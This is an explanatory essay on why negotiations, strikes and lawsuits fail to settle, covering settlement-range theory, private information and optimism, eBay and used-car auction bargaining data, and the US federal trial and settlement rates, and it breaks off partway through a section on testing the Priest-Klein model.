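# Why people fail to settle: evidence from strikes, lawsuits and negotiations, and what carries over to AI negotiators

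## What is a bargaining impasse, and why is it hard to explain?

A bargaining impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement, or that reaches agreement only after a delay that harms the parties. Strikes, lockouts, civil trials and sales that fall through are familiar examples. Economists, legal scholars and psychologists study impasses mostly because so many look avoidable. Workers lose weeks of pay and then sign a contract the firm could have offered at the start, and litigants spend money on lawyers that they could have divided between themselves. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (2000) called the cause of impasse a "major unsolved riddle" of the social sciences. They also found it somewhat paradoxical, since most negotiations last long enough to give the parties ample opportunity to talk.

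### Reservation values and the settlement range

Every party to a negotiation has a fallback if the talks fail, such as keeping the car, going on strike or letting a judge decide. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than take that fallback. A seller who would rather keep a car than take less than $7,000 for it has a reservation value of $7,000. A buyer's reservation value is the most they would pay. If that is $8,000, any price between $7,000 and $8,000 leaves both better off, and this is called the settlement range. If the buyer would pay at most $6,000, the range is empty.

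An impasse is inefficient only if the parties missed a settlement that would have benefited both. In a car sale, if the seller's lowest acceptable price is above the buyer's highest, no such settlement exists, and the car stays with the person who values it more. A count of failed talks therefore overstates the waste. At wholesale used-car auctions, about 35% of negotiations ended without a sale, according to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, but Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated that only 17–24% of negotiating pairs failed to trade even though a sale would have benefited both. Larsen had to estimate this figure because bargainers keep their reservation values (the most they would pay or the least they would accept) to themselves and have good reason to misstate them.

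Unlike a failed car sale, a strike or trial costs money. If the two sides agreed on what the strike or trial would bring, they would always have something to gain by settling first.

### The Hicks paradox

Suppose a union and a firm both foresee that a strike would last six weeks and end at a wage of $30 an hour. Both would do better to sign at $30 on the first day, since the workers would keep six weeks' pay and the firm would keep six weeks' output. The same is true of any other forecast they share. This makes a theory of strikes self-defeating, because if it correctly predicts the strike and its outcome, "the parties can agree to this outcome in advance", as the economist John Kennan wrote in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007). Economists call such unexplained, inefficient delay the Hicks paradox (Fershtman, Safra and Vincent, *Delayed Agreements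 and Nonexpected Utility*, 1991).

The name comes from the British economist John Hicks, who described two schedules in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). One gives the highest wage the employer would pay to avoid a strike of each possible length. The other gives how long the union would strike rather than accept each wage. The wage at which the schedules cross is the most that skilful union negotiators can get. Striking usually won't get more, because the employer will pay only to avoid future losses. After two weeks, settling can't recover what the employer has already lost, and the union has less strength left to continue.

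Hicks concluded that most strikes come from "faulty negotiation". The employer and the union leaders disagree about how long the workers can last, and they deadlock because each side holds out based on its own estimate. He allowed two exceptions. Able leaders will occasionally call a strike because a union that never strikes may lose the ability to do so. And leaders who know they have the best available deal may fail to convince their members.

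Faulty negotiation doesn't explain much, because it leaves open why experienced negotiators keep making the same costly mistake. The opposite puzzle is that strikes are remarkably rare, a point that *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) takes from Kennan. Strikes never idled American workers for more than half of one percent of working days in any year between 1948 and 2005. A good explanation has to account for both why impasses happen and why they are rare.

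### When a lawsuit has room to settle

Lawsuits allow a more exact statement of the problem. In the early 1970s William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out when a settlement range exists, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives the condition in its modern form. Let J be the sum the court will award if the plaintiff wins, and let Pp and Pd be the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. Trial costs the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd.

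The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in Pp·J − Cp and will take nothing less. The defendant expects it to cost Pd·J + Cd and will pay nothing more. The range is empty, and the case goes to trial, when

Pp·J − Cp > Pd·J + Cd, or equivalently Pp − Pd > (Cp + Cd)/J.

The left-hand side is the gap between the two parties' expectations. The right-hand side is their joint cost of a trial as a share of the sum in dispute, J. If J is $100,000 and a trial costs each party $10,000, the right-hand side is 0.2.

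| Plaintiff's estimate (Pp) | Defendant's estimate (Pd) | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 to $60,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 to $60,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 only |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | $70,000 | $60,000 | none |

So the parties can disagree a fair amount and still settle, because settling saves them both the cost of a trial. As the stakes rise, a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a settlement. If J were $1,000,000 and the costs stayed the same, the estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 would put the plaintiff's minimum at $590,000 and the defendant's maximum at $510,000, and the case would go to trial.

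The condition assumes that neither side minds risk, that settling costs nothing, and that the defendant stands to lose exactly what the plaintiff stands to gain. Klerman and Lee show how to relax the last two assumptions. If settling also costs money, only the amount saved by settling instead of going to trial counts, and the threshold falls to (C − S)/J, where C and S are the joint costs of trial and of settlement. If the defendant has more at stake than the plaintiff, the settlement range widens. A doctor who would lose $50,000 in reputation on top of the $100,000 would pay up to $85,000 at Pd = 0.5, enough to satisfy even the plaintiff in the last row.

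If the settlement range is empty, the case will go to trial. A case with a settlement range will settle only if parties always find a deal when one exists, which Klerman and Lee point out is much less obvious. The range also depends on whose estimates are used. In the last row, no deal beat a trial by the parties' own estimates. But they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 80% and 50%, which can't both be right. On any single estimate they might share, the range is $20,000 wide, the amount the trial costs them. Judged by accurate odds, that trial is therefore an inefficient impasse too.

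### Candidate causes

The explanation economists have developed furthest is private information, which means one party knows something relevant to the deal that the other does not. Suppose a defendant knows whether it was careless and the plaintiff does not. Careless defendants lose 80% of the time and careful ones 20%, half are of each kind, and the sums are as before. A careless defendant would pay up to $90,000 to settle and a careful one up to $30,000. The plaintiff can make one final demand. A demand of $30,000 settles every case. A demand of $90,000 settles only with the careless half, and the plaintiff nets $10,000 from each trial against the rest, for an average of $50,000 per case. A rational plaintiff therefore demands $90,000, and half the cases go to trial, although both sides in those cases would have preferred any settlement between $10,000 and $30,000. This happens without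 either side miscalculating, because a careful defendant cannot easily prove that it was careful when a careless one would make the same claims.

This explanation depends largely on the offer being final. Once a defendant has refused $90,000, the plaintiff can infer that it was careful, and both would gain from settling late at $20,000. But if defendants expected a late deal, careless ones would also refuse $90,000 and hold out for it. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) explains that models of strikes have the same weakness. If a union can follow one offer with another immediately, the predicted strike is extremely short, so the theorist has to explain why the union would wait.

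Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists, no voluntary and unsubsidised way of bargaining will secure every worthwhile trade. Their proof assumes that the two valuations are independent and that both parties are risk-neutral. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, work through a case in which each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere on the same scale. Even the best possible procedure loses 16% of the potential gains from trade. On a scale from nothing to $10,000, it allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than $2,500, so a seller at $4,000 and a buyer at $6,000 would not trade.

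On this account, a firm that cannot afford a high wage convinces the union of this by enduring a strike, because its word alone would not be enough. *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2002) models a firm that knows what it can afford and a union that does not. A profitable firm loses too much from a stoppage and settles early at a high wage, while a less profitable one endures the strike and settles at a lower wage. The model predicts more disputes where the union is more uncertain about the firm, and lower settlements after longer disputes. For lawsuits, the private-information account predicts that the better-informed side will win most trials. In the example above, plaintiffs win 20% of the trials, though they would win half of all the cases if every case went to trial.

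There are two reasons to doubt how much private information can explain. First, as Chun and colleagues note, a firm that cannot pay could open its books. Once the poorest firms did so, the next poorest would have reason to follow, until little remained hidden, although accounts do not settle every question about future profits. Second, private information may matter less when people bargain over many things at once. Jackson and colleagues consider a seller and a buyer of four rugs who know the total gain available but not which rugs should change hands. The two always reach a fully efficient outcome if they can name prices for whole bundles, but never do if they haggle rug by rug. Labour contracts cover pay, pensions, sick leave and much else, which may be part of the reason strikes are rare.

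Mutual optimism can cause an impasse even when both parties have the same information. Each party expects to do so well without a deal that they can't both be right, like the plaintiff at 0.8 and the defendant at 0.5. This can happen without bias, because if both sides make honest errors in estimating a case, both will sometimes happen to err in their own favour, and those cases end up in court. Overconfidence, a systematic tendency to rate one's own chances too high, would make such cases more common. *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) uses plaintiffs' win rates to distinguish optimism from private information. As trials become rarer, optimism should push the plaintiffs' share of victories towards one half (the prediction made famous by George Priest and Benjamin Klein), while private information should push it towards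 none or all. Waldfogel's trial data fitted optimism, though rulings before trial showed signs of private information early in a case.

People may also agree on every fact and disagree about what is fair. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* gives the example of two players dividing poker chips. If one thinks it fair to give up at most eight and the other thinks it fair to receive at least twelve, no division satisfies both, and many people would rather take a loss than accept a share they consider unfair. In this case, the players' sense of fairness has changed their reservation values. If each side's idea of fairness is biased towards its own interest, impasses should occur even when both sides have the same information, and correcting the bias should reduce them. Babcock and Loewenstein's 1997 article reviews experiments on both points.

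Distrust can lead a party to value a proposal less because the opponent made it, which is called reactive devaluation. The same terms should do better coming from a neutral person. *Why Negotiations Fail* (Mnookin, 1993) lists reactive devaluation as one of four barriers to agreement. Some parties refuse to settle because the dispute involves a sacred value, one they will not exchange for money. Offering them more money should not help, and there may be no settlement that both sides would prefer to no deal.

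Another of Mnookin's barriers arises when one person bargains and another lives with the result. If the lawyer for the plaintiff at 0.6 in the table receives a third of any recovery and bears the $10,000 cost of trial, the client's minimum rises from $50,000 to $60,000, because the client gives up a third either way and no longer bears the cost of trial. The lawyer expects $10,000 from a trial after costs and would be content with any settlement above $30,000. In unions, the representatives can instead be the ones with a reason not to settle. Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson argued in 1969 that members sometimes expect more than the firm will pay, and that leaders then let a strike happen rather than sign a contract that would look like surrender. Lost pay lowers the members' expectations until the leaders can safely sign. The account predicts fewer strikes when unemployment is high and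 members expect less, which Ashenfelter and Johnson found. Chun and colleagues object that it sidesteps the Hicks paradox, because only the firm in the model chooses its best course while the union follows a fixed rule.

In theory, strikes can happen even when both sides are rational and fully informed. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) describes a bargaining game in which a union may strike for several periods before reaching an agreement. Hicks's union, which strikes to keep its threat credible, is also acting rationally if the next contract is counted along with this one.

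### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes look alike in the records. A union that strikes because it cannot see the firm's profits looks much like a union that has seen the figures and interprets them optimistically, and Chun and colleagues concede that an observer may struggle to tell the two apart. Sharing documents should help in both cases, so even if it works, it may not show which cause was responsible. Babcock and Loewenstein add that good measures of uncertainty are rare. Field studies of private information have therefore mostly tested indirect predictions, such as the link between wages and the length of strikes. Experiments have not strongly supported the specific models either, and researchers cannot fully control what their subjects believe.

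Random assignment solves part of this problem. If a coin toss decides who plays the plaintiff and both players read the same case file, a gap between their estimates must come from the role, not from private information or from hopeful people being the ones who sue. The drawback is that the players are usually not spending their own money on a real lawsuit.

Researchers can also ask real litigants or negotiators, separately and before the outcome, what they expect. They can then put the two answers, Pp and Pd, into the settlement condition to see whether a settlement range existed. This works only if people report their true beliefs rather than their bargaining positions.

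Researchers can compare forecasts or rejected offers with what the court later awards. One disappointed plaintiff doesn't show bias, since an 80% chance of winning fails one time in five, but over hundreds of cases unbiased estimates should be right on average. Even a large sample can mislead, though, because plaintiffs who happen to overestimate their chances are more likely to go to trial. Those who reach court will therefore look overconfident as a group even if plaintiffs in general are not. To separate a general bias from this selection effect, a study also needs the forecasts of those who settled.

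## How often do ordinary negotiations over a price fail?

Haggling over the price of a single item is the simplest kind of negotiation to study because only one number is in dispute, and a few marketplaces and auction houses record every offer, including those in talks that failed. Most other records of bargaining contain only the agreed prices.

### Haggling on eBay

Sellers on eBay can list an item at a fixed price and invite buyers to offer less. The seller can accept an offer, decline it or reply with a counteroffer. Each side may make up to three offers, and each offer lapses after 48 hours. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied 25 million of these exchanges on eBay's American site, over items listed in 2012 and 2013 for up to $1,000. About 55% ended without agreement.

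Most exchanges were short. Buyers opened at 61% of the listed price on average. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined 40%. When sellers declined, 37% of buyers made another offer. Longer exchanges tended to fail when the seller had cut the price only slightly. In exchanges that ended with the seller answering the buyer's second offer, sellers who accepted had earlier cut their price by about $13. Sellers who refused had cut theirs by less than $6, although their items were more expensive and their buyers had raised their offers by more.

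When a negotiation fails, the seller may still sell the item to someone else. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, examined 3.3 million exchanges on eBay's German site. They found that 44% of the exchanges succeeded, but 56% of the listings sold, because some sellers bargained with several buyers. If two people bargain for one painting, at least one must go without, and nothing is lost if it goes to the person who values it more. Other buyers may never have been willing to pay what the seller needed. The eBay records do not include the most each buyer would pay or the least each seller would accept, so it isn't possible to tell from them how many of the failures were inefficient.

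### How many failures waste a worthwhile sale?

Larsen studied about 265,000 attempts to sell a used car between 2007 and 2010 at six American wholesale auction houses, where dealers buy and sell. The way these sales work made it possible to estimate reservation values. The seller sets a secret minimum price and dealers bid against each other. If the highest bid falls short of the minimum, the auction house phones the seller and presents that bid as an opening offer. The seller can accept, walk away or make a counteroffer, which the auction house takes to the buyer.

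As the auction price rises, dealers drop out when it passes what the car is worth to them, so the final price is roughly what the car is worth to the second-highest bidder. From many such prices and the number of bidders, Larsen could work out how buyers' values are spread, including those of the winners.

Sellers' first answers can be used to estimate how much they value their cars. Suppose that the bidding on many similar cars stops at $6,000, and that 50% of the sellers accept, 20% walk away and 30% make a counteroffer. Those who accept must value the car at $6,000 or less, and those who walk away must value it at $6,000 or more. Those who counter could value it at more or less than $6,000. So between 50% and 80% of sellers value the car at $6,000 or less. Repeating this at other prices gives upper and lower limits on the distribution of sellers' values, which is why Larsen's results are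 ranges.

About 35% of the negotiations failed. In more than half of those, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so a sale could have benefited both. These missed sales wasted 17–23% of the possible gains on cars that dealers were selling, and 12–20% on cars from large sellers such as banks and rental companies.

Few of these negotiations involved much haggling. For about three-quarters of the dealers' cars, the seller's first answer ended the negotiation. When the seller made a counteroffer, only about 23% of the negotiations ended in a sale. These cases were harder to begin with, because the seller had already turned down the highest bid.

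Larsen estimates that the loss Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable is small in this market. The best procedure that private information allows would lose only $9–59 per car. Actual bargaining over dealers' cars lost $377–1,123 more than that. Hidden valuations may still be the reason people bluff, but they do not make losses of this size inevitable. Larsen suggests that buyers and sellers may have fallen into a wasteful pattern of play, or that alternating offers by phone may be wasteful however people play. The ideal procedure may also be an unfair benchmark, because its rules could be too complicated for real traders and it assumes that they know how everyone's valuations are distributed.

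The estimates assume that each dealer's valuation depends on that dealer's own customers and stock. If dealers also learn about a car's quality from each other's bids, the final price is a less reliable guide to what any one of them would pay. Larsen thinks dealers probably do this to some extent, but no available method could correct for it.

### Why failure rates differ between settings

Keniston, Larsen and colleagues collected complete sequences of offers from seven very different settings for *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021). They kept only negotiations with at least three offers, which removes the quickest deals and refusals. This raises the failure rate on eBay from 55% to 71%.

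| Setting | Negotiations | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Injury claims against a US insurer | 74,356 | 6% |
| Street bargaining on a Spanish TV game show | 204 | 9% |
| Homes sold through a Colorado broker | 176 | 27% |
| Wholesale used cars in the US | 21,734 | 41% |
| Auto-rickshaw rides in Jaipur, India | 2,058 | 61% |
| eBay's American site | 6,976,776 | 71% |
| Tariffs in the 1950–51 international trade talks | 44,048 | 92% |

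The order roughly follows how much people lose by walking away. An injured person and an insurer can deal only with each other, and face litigation if they don't agree. The game show contestant has three minutes to buy the answer to a question from a passer-by, and gets nothing if they can't agree on a price. A rickshaw passenger can try another driver, and an eBay buyer can look for another listing.

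The 92% failure rate for tariff negotiations should be read more cautiously. Keniston and colleagues counted a tariff of zero and the existing tariff as the first two offers, and the negotiations averaged just over three offers, so most contained only one real proposal. Failure therefore mostly means that one country asked for a lower tariff and did not get it.

### Splitting the difference

In all seven settings, bargainers often propose the midpoint between the last two offers. If a seller asks for $200 and the buyer offers $160, the seller is unusually likely to counter with $180. On eBay, about 7% of offers fell at the midpoint, to the nearest percentage point of the gap, and Backus and colleagues found that these offers were 5–10 percentage points more likely to succeed than expected from the size of the concession. According to Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*,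 people accept an offer that goes 55% of the way less often than one that goes exactly halfway, even though it is more generous. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, report that opponents are also less likely to walk away after a midpoint offer.

The midpoint between two offers usually doesn't divide the gains equally. Suppose the buyer has refused $200 and the seller has refused $160, so the midpoint is $180. If the seller would really take $150 and the buyer would pay $185, that price gives the seller $30 of the gain and the buyer $5, but neither of them knows this. Keniston and colleagues propose that each side draws only a cautious conclusion from a refusal. The seller can't rule out that the item is worth up to $200 to the buyer, and the buyer can't rule out that the seller would take anything above $160. They can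 therefore treat the gap from $160 to $200 as the amount at stake, and $180 divides it evenly.

A shared idea of a fair next step probably helps people to agree, but it can also mislead them. Suppose the seller needs at least $185, the buyer would pay up to $195, and the midpoint between their current offers is $180. A buyer who treats $180 as the fair final price will lose a worthwhile deal. Bargainers can also move the midpoint by opening with an extreme offer, as Backus and Tadelis point out. Sellers are less likely to propose the midpoint after a very low bid, which gives them some protection.

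### Does it help if people can talk?

Until 2016, bargainers on eBay's German site could send each other only numbers. On 23 May that year, eBay began to let them attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer on its website, but not in its mobile app. Backus and colleagues compared buyers who used the website with buyers who used the app in the four weeks before and after the change.

Comparing everyone on the website with everyone on the app avoids the bias in comparing exchanges with and without messages. People tend to write when the item is expensive, and talks over expensive items fail more often anyway. The success rate on the website rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the app. Only about 6% of website exchanges included a message. If the whole gain came from those exchanges, messages raised their chance of a sale by 7.7 points and cut failures by 14%. The margin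 of error is wide, from about 3 to 12 points.

The benefit grew over the first four weeks, while the messages of sellers who bargained repeatedly became more alike, which suggests that they were learning what to write. Backus and Tadelis report that experienced sellers were polite without being effusive, and pointed out fees that the buyer might not expect. The true benefit may be larger than the estimate, because some people may have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay and avoid its fees, and the data would record those sales as failures. The 14% is also measured against all failures, including those where no settlement range existed and no message could have helped.

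### Failure rates in the laboratory

Experimenters set the reservation values, so they know whether a settlement range existed. In experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran from the late 1970s, two people had to agree on how to divide points that were worth more money to one of them than to the other. Both got less than they could have had if they failed to agree, and theory predicts no failures. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, put the rate at 10–20%. Many of these failures came from a dispute over whether to equalise the points or the money. If each point is worth four times as much to the first player, an equal division of 100 points is 50–50, while an equal division of the money gives the first player 20 points and the second 80. Each player tended to favour the division that paid them more.

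Camerer and colleagues ran their own experiment in which only one player knew how much money there was to divide. The sum took one of six values, and each pair had ten seconds to agree on what the uninformed player would receive. In theory, failures should be more common when the sum is small. Suppose the sum is either $2 or $6 and the uninformed player wants half. An informed player with $6 could claim to have only $2, pay $1 and keep $5, where an honest player would keep $3. The claim is believable only if making it carries a risk. If talks over a small sum fail at least 40% of the time, lying earns at most 0.6 × $5 = $3 on average, so the informed player gains nothing by it. Failures can be avoided altogether only if the uninformed player accepts $1 whatever the sum.

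Pairs failed to agree less often as the sum grew. Those that reached agreement split small sums equally. With large sums, most settlements were close to either an equal split or the fixed payment that avoids failures.

When both sides have private information, how often they fail to agree depends heavily on how they communicate. Camerer and colleagues report that failures are fairly common, and close to what theory predicts, when each player can make only one offer, but less common than predicted when people bargain face to face or exchange messages freely. Backus and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Valley and colleagues in which the two players' valuations were spread evenly over the same scale. In theory, even the best possible procedure then loses 16% of the gains from trade. Players who could communicate lost less than that, which would have been impossible if everyone had bargained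 as selfishly as the theory assumes. Other experiments have found that people reveal more of what they know than is in their interest, perhaps because they dislike lying.

### Deadlines

Many agreements come at the last moment. In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that the large majority of agreements in their experiments came just before a deadline that both players knew about. If the amount to be divided does not shrink over time, neither side loses anything by waiting, and each can hope that the other will give way first. But if both wait too long, they can run out of time and miss a deal they would otherwise have made.

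In the experiment reported in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, people with shorter deadlines failed to agree more often and were less likely to settle on an equal split, even though they made similar opening proposals and concessions. The increase in failures was greatest among pairs whose opening proposals were hardest to reconcile.

Negotiations that fail often start to go wrong well before time runs out. Camerer and colleagues trained a statistical model on the offers that pairs made early in their ten seconds. It predicted which pairs would fail to agree about as accurately as a model based on the amount of money they were dividing, and a model that used both was more accurate than either.

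## Which lawsuits reach trial, and what does the trial rate reveal?

American federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. These figures come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, where a case counts as reaching trial if it ended during or after a trial. Another U.S. Courts table, *U.S. District Courts—Civil and Criminal Trials Completed*, lists twice as many civil trials for 2025.

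| Year | Civil cases closed | Cases that reached trial | Share | Trials completed (separate count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% | 11,502 |
| 1995 | 229,325 | 7,443 | 3.2% | 10,395 |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% | 5,305 |
| 2010 | 309,361 | 3,309 | 1.1% | 5,383 |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% | 4,734 |
| 2020 | 270,902 | 1,365 | 0.5% | 2,548 |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% | 3,377 |

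The last column is larger because "trials completed" include any contested hearing at which someone introduces evidence, such as a hearing on an emergency order. They leave out trials before magistrate judges, who assist the district judges. The difference comes entirely from proceedings without a jury, which in 2025 made up 2,329 of the completed trials but only 499 of the cases reaching trial. Jury trials were slightly fewer among completed trials (1,048 against 1,182). Both counts have fallen since 1990, by 82% for cases reaching trial and 71% for completed trials. The decline began long before the period the table covers. George and Yoon, in *The Visible Trial*, give a federal civil trial rate of 15% in 1940 and 12% in 1962.

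The trial rate also depends on which cases the courts close in a given year. In 2025 the Northern District of Florida closed 149,259 civil cases and held 11 trials, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken*. The court was handling the claims of service members who blamed 3M's earplugs for their hearing loss. That litigation included more than 390,000 cases before it ended in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases*, 2025). Without Northern Florida, the national trial rate for 2025 is about 0.6%, slightly above the 2020 figure. So the earplug cases explain the apparent fall since 2020, but not the fall since 1990.

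The effect is already fading. In the year to June 2026, federal courts closed 393,654 civil and criminal cases, a third fewer than the year before, while the number of trials per judgeship stayed at 15 (U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*). The civil trial rate will probably rise in the next annual figures, even if judges hold no more trials.

The overall trial rate of 0.4% is a poor guide to particular kinds of case, some of which could hardly reach trial at all. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* lists nearly 14,000 Social Security cases, in which a federal judge reviews an agency's decision, and five of them went to trial. Of 10,656 general petitions from prisoners challenging their detention under federal law, one did. The trial rate was 1.0% for employment discrimination suits under federal law, 1.6%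 for ordinary patent suits and 6.2% for patent suits over generic drugs.

### A low trial rate is not a high settlement rate

A lawsuit can end without either a trial or a settlement. A judge may dismiss it because the court has no jurisdiction or because the complaint describes no valid legal claim. If the parties do not dispute the important facts, the judge can decide the case from the written filings (summary judgment). If the defendant never responds, the plaintiff can win by default. Plaintiffs also drop cases or stop pursuing them. Many lawyers and legal guides say that about 95% of American lawsuits settle, but Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace this figure to a set of studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of cases filed and called the remainder settlements.

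*What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) examined about 3,300 federal cases from two districts and estimated that 66.9% had settled in 2001–2002. The rate was 71.6% in eastern Pennsylvania and 57.8% in northern Georgia. It varied even more by type of case, from 87.2% for injury and similar claims in Pennsylvania to 27.3% for suits in Georgia accusing officials of violating constitutional rights. Eisenberg and Lanvers concluded that no reasonable method yields an overall rate above 90%.

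Alexander and colleagues studied a much larger set of 346,916 civil cases, filed in 2016 and 2017 in all 94 federal districts and closed by the time they downloaded the records, at least four years after filing. They left out Social Security appeals, prisoners' detention petitions and other cases in which settlement has little meaning, as well as mass litigation like the earplug suits. They used docket sheets, the running logs that courts keep of each case, and trained a language model to recognise entries that record an agreement, using signals such as "joint", "agreed" or "consent".

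About 30% of the cases contained an explicit sign of agreement. Another 26% contained only a voluntary dismissal, in which the plaintiff withdrew some or all of the case without giving a reason on the docket. Some of those plaintiffs had settled privately, and others had given up. The settlement rate is therefore at least 30%, and up to 57% if every voluntary dismissal reflects a deal. Alexander and colleagues lean towards the higher figure, partly because some courts require a voluntary dismissal after the parties settle. Even that figure could be too low, because the researchers checked the filings and found that some entries reading only "motion to dismiss" followed a settlement.

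Most of the cases, 292,911 of them, ended in a single way:

| How the case ended | Share of single-outcome cases |
|---|---|
| Settlement, with explicit signs of agreement | 29.5% |
| Voluntary dismissal only | 25.9% |
| Other dismissal | 22.7% |
| Transfer to another court | 8.5% |
| Dismissal on the defendant's motion | 5.8% |
| Summary judgment | 4.1% |
| Default judgment | 2.6% |
| Administrative closing | 0.5% |
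| Trial | 0.4% |

Another 12% of all the cases had more than one outcome, and 84% of those included a settlement or voluntary dismissal. A judge might throw out one claim and the parties settle the rest, or a plaintiff might settle with one defendant and continue against another. The judiciary's database allows only one outcome per case, and Alexander and colleagues found almost 40,000 settlements and voluntary dismissals missing from it.

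This is why George and Yoon, who used the official database for ten million federal cases filed between 1980 and 2019, calculate a settlement rate of only 21%. They conclude that judges, rather than the parties, resolve more than two-thirds of the cases that stay in federal court. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because it includes voluntary dismissals (9% of all cases) and dismissals that the database records only as "other" (15%).

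State court figures are harder to find because each state and county keeps its own records, and a national count would be extremely expensive. A Hawaii study cited by Alexander and colleagues found that 84% of injury and similar cases settled, compared with 45% of contract cases and 20% of foreclosures. Outside the United States, settlement rates are often 20% or lower, according to Klerman and Lee.

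### Why close cases go to trial

If nearly every lawsuit ends without a trial, the few that are tried may be unusual. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of how tried cases differ from the rest. The model starts from the facts of a case instead of the plaintiff's chance of winning. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with a traffic accident in a 30 mph zone. The driver is liable if the car was travelling faster than 30 mph, and the court will find the true speed. The model assumes that each side estimates the speed imperfectly and is as likely to guess too high as too low.

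Suppose the errors in estimates of the driver's speed follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mph, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 5 mph of the truth. The plaintiff estimates 30 mph, which is exactly the limit, so there is a 50% chance that the true speed was above it. The driver estimates 25 mph and is liable only if that estimate is at least 5 mph too low, which has a 16% chance. The two sides' estimates of the chance that the driver is liable differ by 34 percentage points.

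Now suppose the plaintiff estimates 45 mph and the driver 40. They still disagree by 5 mph, but the plaintiff's chance of winning is 99.9% by the plaintiff's estimate and 97.7% by the driver's, a gap of about 2 points. Klerman and Lee use the same gaps of 34 and 2 points to explain the model, but their case far from the legal standard is on the other side of it.

With the sums used in the first section ($100,000 in dispute and trial costs of $10,000 a side), a gap of more than 20 points leads to a trial. The first pair therefore goes to trial. The second settles, because opponents can disagree about what happened and still agree about who will win.

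With these costs, the model implies that a driver who was going exactly 30 mph would go to trial about 32% of the time. At 40 mph the figure is about 9%, and at 50 mph it is less than one in a thousand. Even the closest cases mostly settle, because a trial happens only if each side's error favours its own case and the two estimates are far enough apart. If the plaintiff underestimates the speed and the driver overestimates it, both are pessimistic and a deal is easy.

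### What the model predicts

Klerman and Lee draw five predictions from the model. The most general is that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. The most famous is that plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as both sides' estimates become more accurate. Suppose 80% of the drivers who are sued were speeding. If every case went to trial, plaintiffs would win 80% of them. But when the estimates are accurate enough, only cases in a narrow band around the 30 mph limit go to trial, and about as many drivers in that band were below the limit as above it. Plaintiffs therefore win about half of these trials, whatever the mix of cases outside the band.

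A weaker version of this prediction is that the win rate at trial will be closer to 50% than if every dispute had gone to trial. Another prediction is that the side with more at stake will win more than half of the trials. For example, if losing would also ruin a doctor's reputation, the doctor will pay more to settle doubtful cases and fight only the stronger ones.

If the last prediction is right and the law changed so that drivers were liable only above 40 mph, the cases near 30 would settle cheaply, those near 40 would go to trial, and plaintiffs would still win about half the trials. Priest and Klein inferred that researchers can't tell from the win rate at trial whether the law favours plaintiffs.

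Priest and Klein argued for these results with graphs, not proofs. In 2016, Lee and Klerman proved that the selection of cases, the approach to 50% and the effect of unequal stakes all follow from the model's assumptions. The weaker version of the 50% prediction holds only for some mixtures of disputes. The claim that win rates are uninformative fails under plausible assumptions, because the parties' estimates are never perfect. When their errors are large enough to produce a fair number of trials, the tried cases cover a wide range of strength, and plaintiffs win more of them if the mix of disputes favours plaintiffs.

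Priest and Klein thought that real courts were close to the limiting case, partly because they assumed that the roughly 99% of American cases that never reached trial had all settled. They also put the saving from settling at a third of the sum in dispute, because a plaintiff's lawyer usually takes a third of the recovery. But under a simple fee of that kind the client pays a third after a settlement too, so the fee doesn't make settling cheaper than a trial. Klerman and Lee consider a settlement rate closer to two-thirds a better estimate for the United States. If they are right, the two sides' forecasts are a good deal less accurate than Priest and Klein thought.

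### Which predictions survived testing?

Testing whether tried cases differ from settled ones requires information about settled cases, which is usually private. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones, and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. Klerman and Lee call this perhaps the best test of the prediction.

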